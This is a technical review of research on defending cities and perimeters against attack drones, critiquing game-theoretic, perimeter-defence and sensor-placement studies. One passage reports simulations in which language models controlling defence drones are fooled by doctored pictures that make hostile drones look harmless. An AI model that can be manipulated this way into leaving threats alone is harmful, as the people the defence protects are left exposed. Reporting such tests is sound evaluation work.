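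A weak baseline can make a gain look much larger. When intruders could manoeuvre, Allen's game-theoretic tactics raised the chance of stopping all of them by only about two percentage points over tactics that already tried to give every intruder a pursuer. The gain would have been about 82 points over defenders that simply chased the nearest intruder, which caught about 80 per cent of individual intruders but had only a 14.6 per cent chance of stopping them all.

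Both defences in the S2D2 tests faced the attacker that S2D2 computes. This attacker sends each drone to a different neighbourhood and never moves it across a boundary. It chooses from S2D2's shortened list of plans, so the tests miss any strong plan that the list leaves out. Tomášek and colleagues checked their 2020 method by measuring how much an attacker could gain with the best reply to it, but Mutzari and colleagues report no such check.

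### Results with random values

On average, the baseline's expected loss was 2.84 times S2D2's. At that ratio, a city that lost 100 with the baseline would lose about 35 with S2D2. The ratio varied between cities, and an average of ratios can exaggerate the typical reduction in loss. For example, if the ratio were 5 in one city and 1 in another, the average would be 3, but S2D2 would reduce the loss by 80 per cent in the first city and not at all in the second.

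The skewed values may explain much of the gain. Suppose each site in a city is worth 12 divided by its rank, so the top four are worth 12, 6, 4 and 3. The highest values in a large Zipf sample fall roughly like this. If the sites are too far apart for one drone to strike two of them, four attack drones would destroy a total value of 25 in an undefended city.

| Defence with four drones | City's expected loss |
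|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| One drone always at each of the four most valuable sites | 7.6 |
| Best mixed strategy | 5.3 |

The fixed plan in the table cuts the loss by a factor of 3.3 without any game theory, and the best mixed strategy improves on it by only 30 per cent. The published tests do not include a fixed plan of this kind, so they do not show how much of S2D2's advantage comes from randomising and pursuit and how much from placing drones at the most valuable sites.

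Mutzari and colleagues found that the advantage depended less on a city's size than on its structure and how values were distributed. The advantage also showed no clear trend whether the attacker had half as many drones as the city, the same number, or twice as many. In five cities with between 2,283 and 125,013 locations, adding defence drones always reduced the loss from a five-drone attack.

In the same five cities, they changed the attacker's rewards by up to 100 per cent after S2D2 had computed its plan, and the defence's results stayed broadly stable. Errors in estimating these rewards tend to cancel out if they are independent from site to site. It would be more dangerous to make the same mistake at every site, for example by expecting attacks on power stations when the attacker prefers crowds.

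In large cities, S2D2 took about 15 times as long to run as the baseline. The largest city took 3.5 hours on one processor, which is acceptable for preparing a plan in advance but too slow for recomputing the plan during an attack.

### Results in the six rated cities

S2D2's advantage was smaller with the officials' ratings. The baseline's loss was on average 1.34 times S2D2's, which Mutzari and colleagues describe as a 34 per cent improvement. A ratio of 1.34 corresponds to a loss about 25 per cent lower than the baseline's.

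The ratio also varied widely between cities. S2D2 did worse than the baseline in one city, and in the other five the ratio ranged from about 1.05 to 2.15. It was close to 2 in two of them, so the remaining three must have averaged only about 1.05 to 1.15 for the overall average to be 1.34. In those three cities, S2D2 was only slightly better than a drone that starts at a random place.

Mutzari and colleagues suspected that the one defeat was caused by the three-point grid of presence probabilities. The grid has no point between 0 and 0.5, although most presence probabilities lie in that range when four drones share 32 neighbourhoods. They repeated the test with ten points, and S2D2 then clearly beat the baseline in all six cities. This supports their explanation, and a planner should use the finer grid despite the extra computing time.

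They also tested S2D2 with 10 per cent errors in the defender's estimates of the attacker's values. S2D2 beat the baseline in every city, and its average advantage rose from 34 to 41 per cent. Worse information should not generally help a defender, so the rise probably reflects chance or the coarse grid. The errors also turned S2D2's one defeat into a win, which suggests that small differences between the two defences in a single city mean little. The ratios do not show how much the errors increased S2D2's own losses, because the baseline's losses may have risen too.

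### One city in detail

Mutzari and colleagues looked more closely at one of the rated cities, which is in the Americas and has more than two million people and 28,671 locations. They varied the number of defence drones, the payload and the battery separately.

| What varied | Baseline's loss divided by S2D2's | S2D2's computing time | Share of sites rated 5 that the attacker destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
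| Defence drones, 4 to 12 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 4 minutes throughout | Fell with more drones |
| Payload, 3 to 7 | 1.7 to 2.7 | Rose steadily to 13 minutes | Rose, then levelled off at 5 |
| Battery, 4 to 8 | 1.7 to 4 | About 16 minutes at 7 and 66 at 8 | Rose with more battery |

The ratios never fall below 1.7, so this must be one of the two cities where S2D2 did best, and its results are a poor guide to the other four.

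With longer battery life, one attack drone can reach several sites rated 5. A larger payload helps until the drone has struck every such site within range, and Mutzari and colleagues think this is why the damage stopped rising at a payload of 5. When the city added defence drones, the share of sites rated 5 that were destroyed fell sharply, but the share of sites rated 4 fell less. Mutzari and colleagues suggest that the attacker turned to sites rated 4 because the city guarded those rated 5 more heavily.

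### How far the drones flew

Drones in the tests probably flew only a short distance. *Urban Spatial Order* (Boeing, 2018) measured street networks in 100 cities with the same software and map source. The typical stretch of street between junctions averaged 66 metres in Middle Eastern and African cities and 99 metres in American and Canadian ones. If S2D2's maps, like Boeing's, have one location per junction, a battery of 6 lets a drone fly about 400 to 600 metres. Even in Shanghai, with the longest streets in the sample, it would fly only about 1.4 kilometres.

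A battery of six steps does not fit the evidence Mutzari and colleagues give for a small battery, that drone flights over The Hague averaged 298 seconds. Six steps in 298 seconds is about 50 seconds a step, which is walking pace on streets of typical length. At 10 metres a second, a drone would cover about 3 kilometres in that time, or 30 to 45 steps.

S2D2 cannot plan for flights of that length on these maps. In the detailed study, one more unit of battery roughly quadrupled the computing time. If that rate continued, planning for a battery of 12 would take about 12 days. A planner could let each location represent a larger area, so that six steps would cover more ground. But the model would then count two drones in the same area as an interception, even if they were several hundred metres apart.

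Short flights also make the one-neighbourhood rule look less restrictive. An average neighbourhood in the detailed study is about 30 junctions across, and even without the rule a drone with a battery of 6 could go only a few steps beyond the boundary. With a battery of 30, the rule might reduce performance much more. The baseline follows the same rule, so no test compares S2D2 with drones that are free to cross boundaries.

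### Did any city meet the conditions of the guarantee?

Mutzari and colleagues do not report that any tested city met the four conditions behind S2D2's error bound. They write that the neighbourhoods were "not always ideal" but that the results were reasonable in most cities. The fixed number of neighbourhoods suggests that the tests relied on K-means, the fallback method, which has no guarantee.

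The six rated cities cannot have met the conditions, because the fourth condition is impossible to meet on a scale of 1 to 5 with these numbers of drones. The randomly valued cities almost certainly didn't meet them either, because the guarantee requires at least 17 neighbourhoods of similar value. With Zipf values, the second most valuable neighbourhood is typically worth only about half as much as the first, and the log-normal values are even more uneven.

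The evidence that S2D2 works in real cities therefore comes entirely from the comparison with the baseline. That comparison cannot show how close S2D2 comes to the best possible defence. The published experiments could have tested this on a map small enough to solve exactly, much as Tomášek and colleagues did on games with up to ten sites, but they did not.

### Perfect interception in every run

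Every test also assumed that interception on contact is certain and that tracking is perfect after the first strike. But in the conservation games of 2019 and 2020, a plan that assumed perfect detection could do worse than having no drones.

The published ratios of 2.84 and 1.34 apply only to drones that never miss. Failed interceptions, which some 2026 models include, would weaken both defences. As the chance of a successful interception fell towards zero, losses under both defences would approach those of an undefended city, so the ratio between the two losses would approach 1.

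## 2026: Defenders that set their own zones

S2D2 draws its neighbourhoods before an attack and never changes them. In research on perimeter defence, a related problem, defenders adjust their own zones while intruders are in the air.

### How perimeter defence differs from a security game

In the *perimeter defence problem*, a team of defenders tries to stop intruders from crossing the boundary of a protected area, such as the grounds of a power station. The intruders appear outside it one after another and often outnumber the defenders. *A Decentralized Multi-UAV Spatio-Temporal Multi-Task Allocation Approach for Perimeter Defense* (Velhal, Sundaram and Sundararajan, 2021) treats each intruder as a task with a place and a deadline. A defender must reach the point where the intruder will cross before the intruder does.

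Defenders in a security game randomise because they do not know where the attacker will strike. In perimeter defence, as Otte and Groß (2026) point out in *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder*, defenders already know where the attacker is, and their difficulty is reaching him in time. *CARE* (Vijay, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2026) also removes the attacker's choices.

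| | Security game such as S2D2's | Perimeter defence in *CARE* |
|---|---|---|
| What decides where attacks come | An attacker who knows the mixed strategy | Chance |
| Value of targets | Differs from site to site | Every crossing counts the same |
| What defenders see | Nothing until an attack drone's first strike | Every intruder within their detection radius |
| What the method produces | Probabilities for the deployment and rules for pursuit | A rule for choosing which intruder to chase next |
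| Measure of success | The city's expected loss | The share of intruders caught |

Intruders are less passive in some other perimeter-defence models. In Shishika, Paulos and Kumar's *Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games* (2019), they work as a team to get as many through as possible. Otte and Groß's attacker is faster than the defenders, sees them all, and runs along the boundary looking for a gap. It slowly outruns the defender in front of it, but the others come round the opposite way and close up ahead of it. By Otte and Groß's formula, four defenders who each block 100 metres can hold a 1,000-metre boundary against an attacker twice as fast as they are, compared with 400 metres if they stand still.

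Exact solutions to games of this kind exist only for small teams, so work on larger ones tends to simplify the intruders.

### How a CARE defender chooses its zone

CARE stands for "Communication-free planning using Adaptive Regions of Engagement". Its defenders move along the edge of a circular territory, while intruders fly straight towards the centre. In the tests, each defender's detection radius is four times the radius of the territory, enough to detect the whole team. But a defender goes after an intruder only if the intruder is closer to it than any teammate is.

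Five defenders evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 100 metres stand 118 metres apart, so each starts with a zone of 118 metres. Each zone changes at every step as the team moves. If a defender's nearest teammate flies off and no other teammate is just as near, the defender's zone widens and it can cover part of the stretch the teammate left.

Within its zone, the defender considers only the intruders that it can reach in time. It gives each one a score,

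(*d* + *h*/2) × *t*²,

and chases the one with the lowest. Here *d* is the defender's distance along the edge to the crossing point, *h* is how far the intruder still has to fly, and *t* is the time before it crosses. Suppose all drones fly at 10 metres a second. One intruder is 60 metres out and will cross 40 metres from the defender, so it scores 70 × 36 = 2,520. Another is 100 metres out and will cross only 10 metres away, but it scores 60 × 100 = 6,000. The defender takes the first, which is the more urgent.

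Two defenders can choose the same intruder because they exchange no messages, but the duplication ends as they fly. Suppose two defenders stand 100 metres apart on a straight stretch and fly at 20 metres a second. An intruder 60 metres out, flying at 10 metres a second, is heading for a point 30 metres from the first defender and 70 metres from the second. The intruder is 67 metres from the first defender and 92 from the second, so both set off. Half a second later, the defenders are 80 metres apart and the second is 81 metres from the intruder. The intruder is now outside the second defender's zone, so that defender drops the chase.

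CARE also changes where the defenders wait. Each defender has a *home*, the position it returns to when it has no intruder to chase, and the homes start out evenly spaced. Each defender stores the directions of the last 25 intruders it detected, and its home drifts towards the centre of the arrivals on its own stretch of the edge. The home moves at no more than half the defender's normal top speed, so that neighbouring defenders' zones do not shift much during a chase.

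### Results against partitioning and an auction

Vijay and colleagues compared CARE with two methods that need communication. In *adaptive partitioning*, which Macharet, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Adaptive Partitioning for Coordinated Multi-agent Perimeter Defense*, each defender is responsible for one arc of the boundary. Neighbouring defenders share information and shift the borders between their arcs towards the side where more intruders arrive. The second method is an auction designed by Velhal and colleagues, in which defenders bid for intruders and exchange bids until they agree on who takes which. Two of the auction's three designers also worked on CARE. CARE scores intruders with the auction's formula, so the comparison mostly isolates the way defenders coordinate.

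The tests covered 193 scenarios with three to six defenders and varying arrival rates and speeds. Each method played 200 episodes of every scenario, 38,600 in all, against identical intruders.

| Method | Messages between defenders | Share of intruders caught |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | None | 0.787 |
| Auction | Unrestricted | 0.782 |
| Adaptive partitioning | Between neighbours | 0.775 |
| CARE with zones frozen at their starting size | None | 0.749 |
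| CARE with fixed homes | None | 0.739 |
| Auction | None | 0.622 |

CARE's average lead over the auction comes entirely from quiet scenarios. In the 39 scenarios with the lowest arrival rate, CARE was ahead by 0.085, while at every higher rate the auction was ahead by 0.010 to 0.023. If fewer than about 15 per cent of the scenarios had been quiet, instead of 20 per cent, the auction would have been ahead on average. The auction was also designed on the assumption that defenders are faster than intruders, and 20 scenarios did not meet it.

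CARE's result against adaptive partitioning depended on team size. It led by 0.026 with six defenders and by 0.021 with five, and was about level with four. With three it was worse by 0.013, losing clearly in 26 of 40 scenarios and winning in five. The same trend appeared when Vijay and colleagues held the number of intruders per defender constant, so small teams' heavier workload does not explain it. They suggest that in a team of three, each defender neighbours both of the others, so one that flies far from home distorts everybody's stretch. Partitioning avoids this because the defenders agree on the borders.

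Fixed homes lowered CARE's capture rate by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.038 when its zones could not change size. The drop was largest when most intruders came from one direction. Drifting homes raised the capture rate by 0.04 in the quietest tests with fairly widely spread arrivals, and by about 0.25 in the busier tests with arrivals in a narrow sector. The auction with unrestricted messages outperformed CARE in these lopsided scenarios by 0.036 on average.

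Ten scenarios had intruders that zigzagged or spiralled inwards, so every method mispredicted where they would cross. Compared with straight flight, CARE lost 0.021 and partitioning lost 0.056. Under partitioning, a zigzagging intruder can pass from one defender's arc into another's during the chase, whereas a CARE defender checks only whether the intruder is closer to it than its nearest teammate is.

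### When defenders can do without messages

Vijay and colleagues also let CARE's defenders tell each other which intruder they were chasing, and a defender gave up any intruder that a closer teammate had claimed. This raised the capture rate by only 0.0004, whereas removing the messages from the auction lowered its rate by 0.161.

The small gain makes sense because a CARE defender already observes nearly everything that a message could contain. It sees every teammate and detects approaching intruders exactly and instantly, with no misses or false alarms. If a defender in the ring of five failed to see its two nearest neighbours, its zone would grow from 118 metres to 190, the distance to the next defender it could see, and it would start chasing intruders that its neighbours should handle. Vijay and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noisy or intermittent detection. Their flight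 test, in which two small drones guarded a circle half a metre in radius against two others, showed only that the rule runs on real aircraft.

Messages mattered much more in the simulations in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), where large language models controlled four defenders and the two or four intruders they faced. At least one intruder got through in 15 per cent of episodes when the defenders held an auction, and in 29 per cent when each picked its own best task. Without the auction, several defenders could keep chasing the same intruder, because nothing like CARE's shrinking zone made them stop. Each defender could also see only a 60-degree cone in front of it.

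A single commander who assigned every defender had a breach rate of 32 per cent, no better than the independent defenders. A poor network also hurt the commander most. When the defenders' radios had a short range, its breach rate rose by 18 percentage points, though the estimate is rough (anything from 1 to 36 points fits the data). No network problem changed the auction team's rate by more than 5 points. Part of the commander's weakness came from the cheap language model that Ullah and colleagues used. On a perfect network, a stronger model in the same role cut the breach rate by 12 points.

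### Central control with full information

In Allen's study for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, central control works far better because the coordinator is a mathematical program that tracks every drone and never loses contact with the defenders. It uses no zones and can send any defender after any intruder.

Both main tactics in the study start by assigning targets in the same way. The first defender assigned to an intruder earns one point, a second adds a tenth of a point and a third adds a hundredth. The program subtracts up to a quarter of a point for distance. Covering an intruder that nobody is chasing is therefore worth at least 0.75 points, while adding a second defender to another intruder is worth at most 0.1, so the program doubles up only when every intruder has a pursuer. CARE has no such safeguard and relies on duplicate assignments resolving themselves.

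In the simpler tactic, each defender then turns towards its assigned target. In the game-theoretic one, the program uses the assignment as a first guess and repeatedly computes how both teams would fly if each responded as well as it could to the other. It may end up sending a defender after a different intruder.

Against intruders that made evasive turns, anticipating the opponent raised the share of attacks stopped completely from 94.6 to 96.8 per cent, or about 11 more attacks in 500. Because Allen tested both tactics on the same attacks, he could put the probability of a real advantage at 99.9 per cent. Against intruders that flew straight, the share rose only from 95.8 to 96.6 per cent, and the probability fell to 86 per cent. Both tactics rely on the same all-seeing coordinator, so the 2.2-point gain measures the benefit of anticipating the opponent, not the benefit of central control.

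These percentages are not comparable with CARE's 0.787, which is the share of individual intruders caught. If a team caught each of ten intruders independently with that probability, it would stop all ten only 9 per cent of the time. The tasks also differ. Allen's defenders were never outnumbered, but each interception destroyed both drones. CARE's defenders could catch one intruder after another, but in some scenarios five defenders faced 25 intruders.

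### Large defences built from small teams

Douglas and colleagues divide the work among the small teams described earlier. A team wins if no attacker reaches the target. To compare ways of splitting up the attackers, the program multiplies the teams' win rates, which treats the fights as independent.

The independence assumption was far too optimistic. Under it, five fights of two against two look better for ten defenders against ten attackers than the split that gave 79 per cent earlier. The best pairs won 98 per cent of the time, so the probability of winning all five fights would be 90 per cent. But when Douglas and colleagues put assembled teams into the full simulation, the best of them won 52 per cent of the time. The attackers all head for the same target, so the separate fights take place in the same airspace.

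After this test, the program revises its estimates for the small teams and builds new large teams. The table shows the best team's win rate at each stage.

| Attackers | Defenders | Direct search, no small teams | Assembled from small teams | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
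| 30 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Building from small teams made a great difference at every size. Refinement helped the best team mainly when defenders were scarce, and it changed almost nothing with three defenders for every two attackers. Large fights remained a problem throughout. At the refined rate, defenders would win all of three separate fights of 15 against 10 attackers 68 per cent of the time, but 45 defenders beat 30 attackers only 52 per cent of the time.

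Defenders in the successful large teams mostly either flew to where an attacker was going to be or went for the attacker that posed the greatest threat. A few defenders, chiefly in teams with little numerical advantage, circled the target or patrolled around it. Holding a position was thus a minor part of a good defence in this setting, where every drone was visible and there was only one target to protect.

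### Fixed and flexible zones against an attacker who can choose

CARE lost 0.038 with frozen zones, but this does not measure how much S2D2 loses by fixing its neighbourhoods. A frozen CARE zone keeps its size but still moves with its defender and can overlap with others, whereas an S2D2 drone stops at a fixed border. Adaptive partitioning is a closer comparison because its arcs have definite borders. It came within 0.012 of CARE, so borders did little harm when they could move with demand.

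Flexible zones would not help in a city that meets S2D2's conditions, since drones there cannot usefully cross between neighbourhoods. They might help where the fallback method puts a border between two important sites that are close together, because a drone following a rule like CARE's would cross the border unless a teammate was closer. Nobody has tested this combination, and S2D2 could no longer solve each neighbourhood separately if it were used.

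*Adversarial Fence Patrolling* (Oshrat, Agmon and Kraus, 2020) gives some evidence on zones from a game with a strategic opponent. Robots patrol a fence, and at each step a robot chooses at random whether to go on or turn back. The intruder knows the probabilities, sees the robots, and picks the best place and moment to cross. When the fence has nine segments and crossing takes six steps, two robots with separate zones of four and five segments detect the intruder with probability 0.52. If each zone has five segments and the two share the middle one, the probability rises to 0.62. The ends of a zone are its weakest points, and sharing one end lets each robot spend more time at the other.

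Overlap can also make the patrol worse. On a ten-segment fence that takes an intruder five steps to cross, two separate zones of five segments are better than two overlapping zones of six, because each robot has less fence to patrol. Oshrat and colleagues found support for overlapping zones, but they set the zones in advance and so did not test zones that move.

A strategic attacker could exploit the drifting homes, the most valuable part of CARE. The drift works because the simulated intruders keep coming from the same directions, so past arrivals predict future ones. A simpler example is a defender who guards one of two gates and always chooses the gate where the last intruder appeared. If each intruder independently has a 90 per cent chance of coming to the first gate, she meets 82 per cent of them. An attacker who knows her rule goes to the other gate every time, and she meets none. If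 she chose her gate by tossing a coin, she would meet half of the intruders in either case. CARE averages over 25 arrivals and so would react more slowly, but it has no random element. Vijay and colleagues also fixed each intruder's route before it appeared.

Allen's intruders and those of Douglas and colleagues do not respond to the defenders either. Ullah and colleagues' intruders decide only whether to attack or evade. None of these simulations lets an attacker study the defence beforehand, as S2D2 assumes, and choose where it is weakest. Lin (2019) studied an attacker who watches the defence in an older patrol model, *Optimal Patrol on a Perimeter*, and showed that uniformed patrols can detect an attack as often as undercover ones, even if the attacker times his move by watching them pass, provided the defender randomises their spacing in the right way.

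## 2026: Missed detections, misidentified drones and failed interceptions

In S2D2, the city cannot see an attack drone until its first strike, then tracks it perfectly. In most 2026 perimeter-defence simulations, defenders see every intruder in range. In nearly all of these models, a defender that reaches an intruder stops it. Real defences can fail to detect a drone, identify it as hostile, reach it or stop it. Public evidence covers the early steps better than it covers stopping the drone.

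### Detecting a drone

Between September 2023 and September 2024, three sensors in The Hague recorded 11,622 drone flights, more than the city and its police had expected. The sensors pick up the radio signals between a drone and its operator. According to the Municipality of The Hague's *More than 11,600 drone flights have been detected in The Hague*, the true number was probably higher, because tall buildings interrupt the signals. Nobody knows how many flights the sensors missed, so the detection rate cannot be calculated, but the effect of tall buildings suggests that it varies across a city.

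According to *Drone safety events* by LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, controllers cannot see drones on radar or from the tower and mostly rely on pilots' reports. Pilots find it hard to judge a drone's height and distance.

Two groups published models in 2026 that treat detection as a matter of chance. *A Surveillance Evasion Game with Continuous Sensor Redeployment via Bilevel Optimization* (Kim, Pant and colleagues, 2026) describes a zero-sum game between a set of sensors and a drone crossing a built-up area. The defender mounts the sensors on buildings and can slide them along the walls. Some sensors see in every direction, while others have a narrow view and turn back and forth. A sensor is less likely to detect a drone that is further away. The attacker knows where the sensors are and chooses the path with the lowest total chance of detection.

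The program starts with the sensors in random places and finds the attacker's best path. It then moves the sensors to cover that path better, and repeats both steps until neither side can gain from a small change. In 500 simulated trials, the average chance of detection rose from 0.10 with random placement to 0.42 after the sensors' last reply. It was 0.36 after the attacker's last reply, so in both cases the drone had a better than even chance of crossing unseen. These last two figures would be equal at a true equilibrium, so a cautious planner should use the lower one.

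Kim and colleagues also ran their plan on a model airfield with three cameras and a small drone. Detection rose from 0.68 to 0.95, but they calculated these figures from the model instead of counting how often the cameras noticed the drone.

The calculation treats every moment of the flight as an independent chance of detection. If a sensor has a 5 per cent chance of detecting a drone at each of 20 moments, it detects the drone 64 per cent of the time. But a sensor that misses a drone because a wall is in the way will probably miss it again a second later. In the extreme case where all 20 moments succeed or fail together, the chance of detection stays at 5 per cent.

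In Kim and colleagues' game, the sensors have one fixed arrangement, which the attacker knows. In *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection*, Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2026) let the defender change the sensors' directions at random from one day to the next. Their map is a grid of nine rooms with 14 places for a sensor, and each sensor covers three cells in one of four directions. The intruder chooses among 50 paths. In most of the tests, a sensor's chance of noticing an intruder in a cell it covered was between 0.2 and 0.8.

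Ten sensors can face in more than a million combinations of directions. Bhargav and colleagues avoid listing them by scoring each outcome with the logarithm of the chance of a miss. The scores of separate sensors add up, so the program can improve each sensor's random schedule separately. To choose locations, the program adds one sensor at a time, placing each where it helps most. In tests small enough to check every option, this method averaged 92 per cent of the best possible score and matched it in more than half the cases. Choosing locations and schedules together did better than choosing either one at random.

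The logarithms have a drawback, because the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. Suppose one sensor, with a detection chance of 0.8 per cell, can face either of two corridors. An intruder crosses three of its cells in the first corridor and one in the second. Under the logarithmic score, watching the first corridor is worth three times as much as watching the second, so in the balanced plan the sensor watches the first only a quarter of the time. An intruder who knows this takes the first corridor, and the sensor detects him 25 per cent of the time. If the sensor watched the first corridor 45 per cent of the time, it would detect him 44 per cent of the time whichever corridor he took.

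Mobile defenders also have to decide where to look. In the simulations by Ullah and colleagues, where language models control the drones, a defender sees perfectly but only within a narrow cone. Of the single commander's roughly 39,000 orders, 16 sent a drone to search and the rest kept drones at their stations or in pursuit. Intruders spent 59 per cent of their time unseen by any defender against the single commander, compared with 41 per cent against the team that divided its tasks by auction.

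### Telling hostile drones from harmless ones

Most drones over a city are harmless. A study of drone use by terrorists, criminals, lone attackers and states found only 34 attacks or attempted attacks between 2010 and 2025 (Leiden University, 2026). More than half of the plots were never carried out. The number is rising, with eight incidents in each of the last two years.

Even if all eight incidents of 2024 had happened in The Hague, they would make up about one in 1,450 of the flights that the city's sensors recorded in a year. A system there that recognised every hostile drone and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise about 116 false alarms a year and at most eight real ones, so about 15 alarms in 16 would be false.

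A drone's location does not show its pilot's intent. Many of the flights in The Hague were in no-fly zones, such as those around ministries and royal palaces, but the municipality does not know why people flew there or whether they had permission. Small models that need no pilot's certificate made up 73 per cent of detections. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, some of the 22 reports of drones in Dutch airport no-fly zones in the first nine months of 2025 turned out not to involve drones.

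GUARDSS allowed for missed attackers but left out false alarms, which use up a defender's time. The Hague's sensors recorded about 32 flights a day. One defence drone that spent ten minutes inspecting each flight would be busy for more than a fifth of the day, and longer in good weather, when people fly more. If a sensor first ruled out 95 per cent of the flights, the drone would be busy for about 16 minutes a day. False alarms are much more expensive when interceptors can be used only once. A city that sent one after 5 per cent of The Hague's flights would waste about 580 a year.

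Ullah and colleagues tested how well language models make this distinction by adding a bird and two civilian drones to simulations with four intruders. They gave the models a picture of each object along with its position and speed. A defender that collided with the bird or a civilian drone was lost. Over five episodes, each of the three teams that used a cheap model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost three to five of its 20 defenders this way. Civilian drones caused 11 of the 12 losses. The two teams that used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, lost none.

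The team's rules could lead to a loss even when a model judged a drone correctly. In one version, the model could give a harmless drone a low priority but could not tell a defender to ignore it, so a defender with no higher-priority target might still go after it.

The stronger model was less reliable when appearances were misleading. When Ullah and colleagues changed the pictures so that intruders looked harmless, it left them alone in about 60 per cent of its decisions. Its two teams destroyed four and two of the 20 intruders, down from 20 and 14 with accurate pictures. Adding a one-sentence warning to the instructions raised both totals to 14, but it helped the cheap model much less. The size of these effects in real use is uncertain because each team played only five episodes and the pictures were stock photographs instead of views from a drone's camera.

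Defenders can also supply false information. In another test, one defender reported an intruder in the wrong place, and the commander's breach rate rose by 12 percentage points, although the data were consistent with anything from a 4-point fall to a 27-point rise. Intruders got through in 4 of 60 such episodes with the stronger model in command, compared with 22 of 60 with the weaker one.

### Reaching the drone in time

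SkeyDrone, a Belgian company that tracks drones, detected 31,196 flights in 2024. According to UAS Vision's *SkeyDrone Shares 2024 Drone Detection Insights*, they lasted four and a half minutes on average, and the longest took almost two hours. The average is close to the 298 seconds that Mutzari and colleagues cite for The Hague. Most of the flights SkeyDrone detected were presumably innocent, so their length is only a rough guide to how long an attack would last. A defence drone that flies at 15 metres a second loses 900 metres of reach for each minute the city spends on identification.

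Interception time depends on the intruder's direction as well as its distance. *To Catch an Intruder* (Atkinson, Kress and Szechtman, 2017) studies where an interceptor should wait for smugglers' boats. An interceptor flying at speed *v* takes roughly *d*/(*v* + *u*) to meet an intruder approaching head-on at speed *u* from a distance *d*, and roughly *d*/(*v* − *u*) to catch one from behind. If the interceptor flies at 20 metres a second, the intruder flies at 10 and they start 300 metres apart, a head-on interception takes about 10 seconds and a chase takes about 30.

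The best place for an interceptor to wait is some way behind the line where sensors first detect intruders, so that most intruders come towards it. Atkinson and colleagues prove that this place is never on the line, and that its distance from the line grows in proportion to the line's length. Under S2D2's rules both sides fly at the same speed, so a defence drone can't catch an attack drone by chasing it from behind. It has to get ahead, so the `catch` routine looks for a site that the defence drone can reach first.

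In Ullah and colleagues' tests, the median call took 2.0 seconds with the cheap language model and 5.7 seconds with the stronger one. The simulation paused during each call and counted it as a tenth of a second. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers about 85 metres in 5.7 seconds, so the simulated results are more favourable than a live system's would be.

Pandey and Muniraj combine uncertain sensing with movement in a simulation where six defenders protect a cylindrical zone from ten intruders. A central computer assigns defenders using only the intruders that its sensors have detected. The chance of detection falls as distance increases and as the signal weakens. Over 5,000 runs, the defenders caught 99.9 per cent of intruders with perfect sensing and 85.6 per cent with uncertain sensing. If each interception were independent, the defenders would stop all ten intruders 99 per cent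 of the time with perfect sensing and 21 per cent with uncertain sensing.

Pandey and Muniraj then removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. For each version, the table shows the share of 100 runs in which no intruder got through.

| Conditions | Full method | Priority by urgency alone | Greedy assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Sensors report only surer detections | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
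| Slower defenders, shorter capture distance | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

With 100 runs, differences of a few points could be chance. Matching all defenders to all intruders at once clearly beat a simple greedy rule, at least when the defenders were fast enough. The elaborate risk prediction brought no measurable improvement over estimating how soon each intruder would arrive. Stricter sensors did not visibly hurt the defence, so the test does not support the idea that better sensing would have helped under those conditions.

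They also derive a bound on how long it takes to remove every intruder after the first detection. Let Θ be the chance that an interception attempt succeeds in one decision period, multiplied by the share of possible attempts that the defenders actually make. With *A* intruders and *D* defenders, where *A* is larger than *D*, the bound on the average number of periods is

(*A* − *D*)/(Θ*D*) + (1 + ln *D*)/Θ.

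For ten intruders and six defenders, Θ was about 0.155 under standard conditions, which gives a bound of about 22 periods. Halving Θ doubles the bound to about 45. The formula does not cover whether the intruders arrive first, so a proof that the defenders eventually remove every intruder is compatible with a success rate of 0.23.

### Stopping it

Published interception figures tend to include successes but not attempts. During the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague, the Dutch defence ministry said that soldiers had "neutralized countless drones", as reported in CUAS Hub's *Multiple drones downed over The Hague during NATO summit*. The figure of 170 interceptions for the US Army's Coyote also omits attempts. A planner needs the number of successes and attempts, and preferably the conditions in which they took place, since a success rate from a test range may not apply between buildings.

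If interceptors sometimes miss, a city may want to send more than one at the same target. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) considers identical interceptors and identical threats. Each interceptor hits with probability *p*, and the defender launches them all at once, so it cannot respond to a miss. Hong proves that spreading the interceptors as evenly as possible across the threats minimises the average number that get through, whatever the value of *p*.

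A second interceptor helps only if the first one misses. The first prevents one threat's worth of damage with probability *p*, the second adds *p*(1 − *p*) to that probability, and the third adds *p*(1 − *p*)². Moving an interceptor from a threat with several to a threat with none therefore always reduces expected damage.

| Interceptors | Threats | Hit chance | Missed with even spread | Missed with random assignment |
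|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 20 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Coordination helps more when interceptors are accurate, because random assignment then wastes shots on threats that another interceptor would have stopped. Allen's assignment program also limits this duplication by sending a second defender after an intruder only when every intruder already has one.

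Hong's result depends on the threats being equal. Suppose two interceptors, each with a chance *p* of hitting, face two drones, one heading for a site worth 12 and the other for a site worth 3. Sending one interceptor after each drone saves 15*p* on average. Sending both after the drone heading for the more valuable site saves 24*p* − 12*p*², which is more when *p* is below 0.75. When *p* is 0.5, sending both after that drone saves 9 and splitting them saves 7.5. A city could do better than either plan if it had time to see whether the first interceptor hit before sending the second.

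### Multiplying the four steps

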